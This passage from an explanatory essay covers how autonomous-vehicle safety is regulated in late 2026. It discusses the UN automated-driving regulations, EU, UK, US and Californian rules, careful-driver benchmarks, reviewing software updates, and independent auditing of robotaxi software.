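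Krügel and Uhl found less selfishness when they asked about ordinary traffic instead of certain death. They showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how the car should drive. Participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others, rather than simply keeping as far as possible from a collision. Planners mostly handle ordinary traffic, so these answers are better evidence about weights than the dilemmas are. They also suggest that passengers might accept a setting like Tolksdorf's collective one. But people who accept a risk in a picture may feel differently about a car they have paid for, and a survey in one country can't be used to set weights for others.

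Deciding how to divide risk between people also does not settle how much travel time a society would give up to lower the total risk. A government could ask the public this using the parked-van example, stating the travel time saved per injury, and then set a limit on risk. Engineers could choose any weights that kept the car within that limit.

### The law in late 2026

None of the rules described below sets such a limit. The most ambitious are two texts that the UN forum on vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

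Neither was binding on manufacturers by late 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that even then, the regulation won't automatically allow driverless vehicles onto public roads. Countries will issue their own approvals based on it.

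Both texts require a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car that passes parked vans, the claim might be that it injures no more pedestrians than a careful driver would, and the evidence might be simulated passes, track tests with dummies and speeds recorded in traffic. No single kind of test is enough, according to the law firm's summary, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026). Manufacturers must also manage safety throughout the system's life, equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data, and report incidents and failures after release.

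A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told delegates that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports this approach and prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. A fixed list of tests would go out of date quickly, and developers could tune their cars to it. The disadvantage is that a company can write its own definition of acceptable risk into the safety case and then show that it meets that definition.

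The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out an EU approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires an approval authority to assess the manufacturer's safety concept and audit how the manufacturer manages safety. Protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside, and the vehicle's collision avoidance should account for how vulnerable each road user is. These provisions would rule out a planner that puts its occupants' safety above everyone else's, but they don't specify numerically how much weight to give each person's safety.

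Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The government can meet the second aim even if pedestrians are worse off, as in the example of the fleet that injures 12 instead of 10. The Act also sets up authorisation and licensing, but in July 2026 Gardner reported that the government still had to develop the secondary legislation needed to put much of this into practice.

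American federal law requires no prior approval for new vehicles or for updates to their software. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says the global text includes a requirement for a valid safety case. The United States would have to write that requirement into its own rules before it took effect there, and it can decline if it explains in writing why it can't adopt it. For now, NHTSA relies on recalls, investigations and crash reports. It has asked to renew the crash-reporting requirement for three years, in a streamlined form that it says focuses on safety-critical information.

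California is stricter. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers in them. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, which gives the state a record of failures to yield that cause no injury.

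### How careful is a careful driver?

The UN texts and the British Act use much the same standard for the car, a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance on the UN regulation lets manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed wording under which manufacturers could use different approaches and the authorities would not presume any of them to be better.

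Whether a car passes could depend on which human driver it is compared with. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo compared its car with an attentive human who approached at the same speed but braked less quickly. The car would probably do worse than a careful driver who had already slowed for the queue outside the school.

A standard for the whole drive can also hide the risk to pedestrians in an average. Gardner's summary of the UN regulation describes a duty to create no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users, but mentions no separate figure for pedestrians. An approval authority could still require the manufacturer to report approach speeds and estimated injury risk to pedestrians at crosswalks, beside parked vehicles and near schools, with separate results for children and adults. This evidence would fit naturally in the safety case, which is meant to support specific claims.

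The authority needs considerable expertise to judge such evidence, and it may be judging on behalf of many countries, because countries in the agreement behind the UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a Swiss delegate asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply in a country that only accepts an approval granted elsewhere. A British delegate answered that only the authority granting the approval has to meet them. A manufacturer could therefore prefer an authority that asks easier questions, though each country still decides whether to allow the vehicles on its roads.

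The experts who wrote the regulations still have work to do on end-to-end models. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems, safety cases and the assessment of competent and careful driving on the agenda for the working group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport, calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

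### Updates, secrecy and outside auditors

A safety case describes the software as it was when the case was written. Countries that approve vehicles before sale generally require manufacturers to tell the authority about changes to an approved type, and the authority then decides whether new tests are needed. The UN forum's 2024 guidance on AI calls for renewed certification after a significant change to a certified function, which also leaves little room for a car that learns as it drives. It is hard to decide which changes are significant, because retraining can leave every listed function in place and still make the car pass vans 3 km/h faster.

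Developers have a reasonable case for releasing updates quickly, although updates can also introduce faults. An update introduced Waymo's school bus fault, and Waymo corrected it within weeks of finding it. A slow approval process would have left the fault on the road for longer.

Whether reviewing updates before release prevents more injuries than it causes depends partly on how often updates are bad and how long the review takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet injures one pedestrian a month. A good update lowers that rate by 10 per cent, so delaying it for a month leads to 0.1 extra injuries. A bad update doubles the rate and goes unnoticed for two months, which leads to 2 extra injuries. A month-long review that caught every bad update would prevent more injuries than it caused if more than about 1 update in 21 was bad. If the same review took a day, the threshold would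 be about 1 in 600.

Automating the check removes much of the conflict between releasing updates quickly and checking them. An authority could keep a simulator with scenes hidden from the companies, run each new version through it overnight, and hold back only versions that drive less cautiously around pedestrians. It could also let companies immediately release changes that make a car stop or slow down in more situations. It would still examine these changes afterwards, because unexpected stops can also cause crashes.

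Companies also have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor could copy a network from its weights, and street recordings show people's faces and movements. Manufacturers might tell approval authorities less if those authorities could publish whatever they learned.

None of this is an argument against an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The usual alternative is to rely on the company's own account, and that has failed before. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then one of Waymo's main competitors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted sending federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

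Current law gives access mainly to officials. Approval authorities can examine a manufacturer's evidence, NHTSA can demand documents in an investigation, and the British Act provides for government inspectors and makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information. None of these powers lets a university laboratory or a pedestrians' organisation run its own tests on the software. Governments could allow independent testing by licensing auditors, paying them from an industry levy so that no company chooses its own examiner, and letting them test each release in a secure facility.

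The auditors could then publish the system's behaviour and keep the network secret, since a pedestrian would have no use for its billion weights. Someone who lives beside the parked vans could understand a notice that the latest version passes her street at 34 km/h instead of 31, and an estimate of how that changes her chance of injury.
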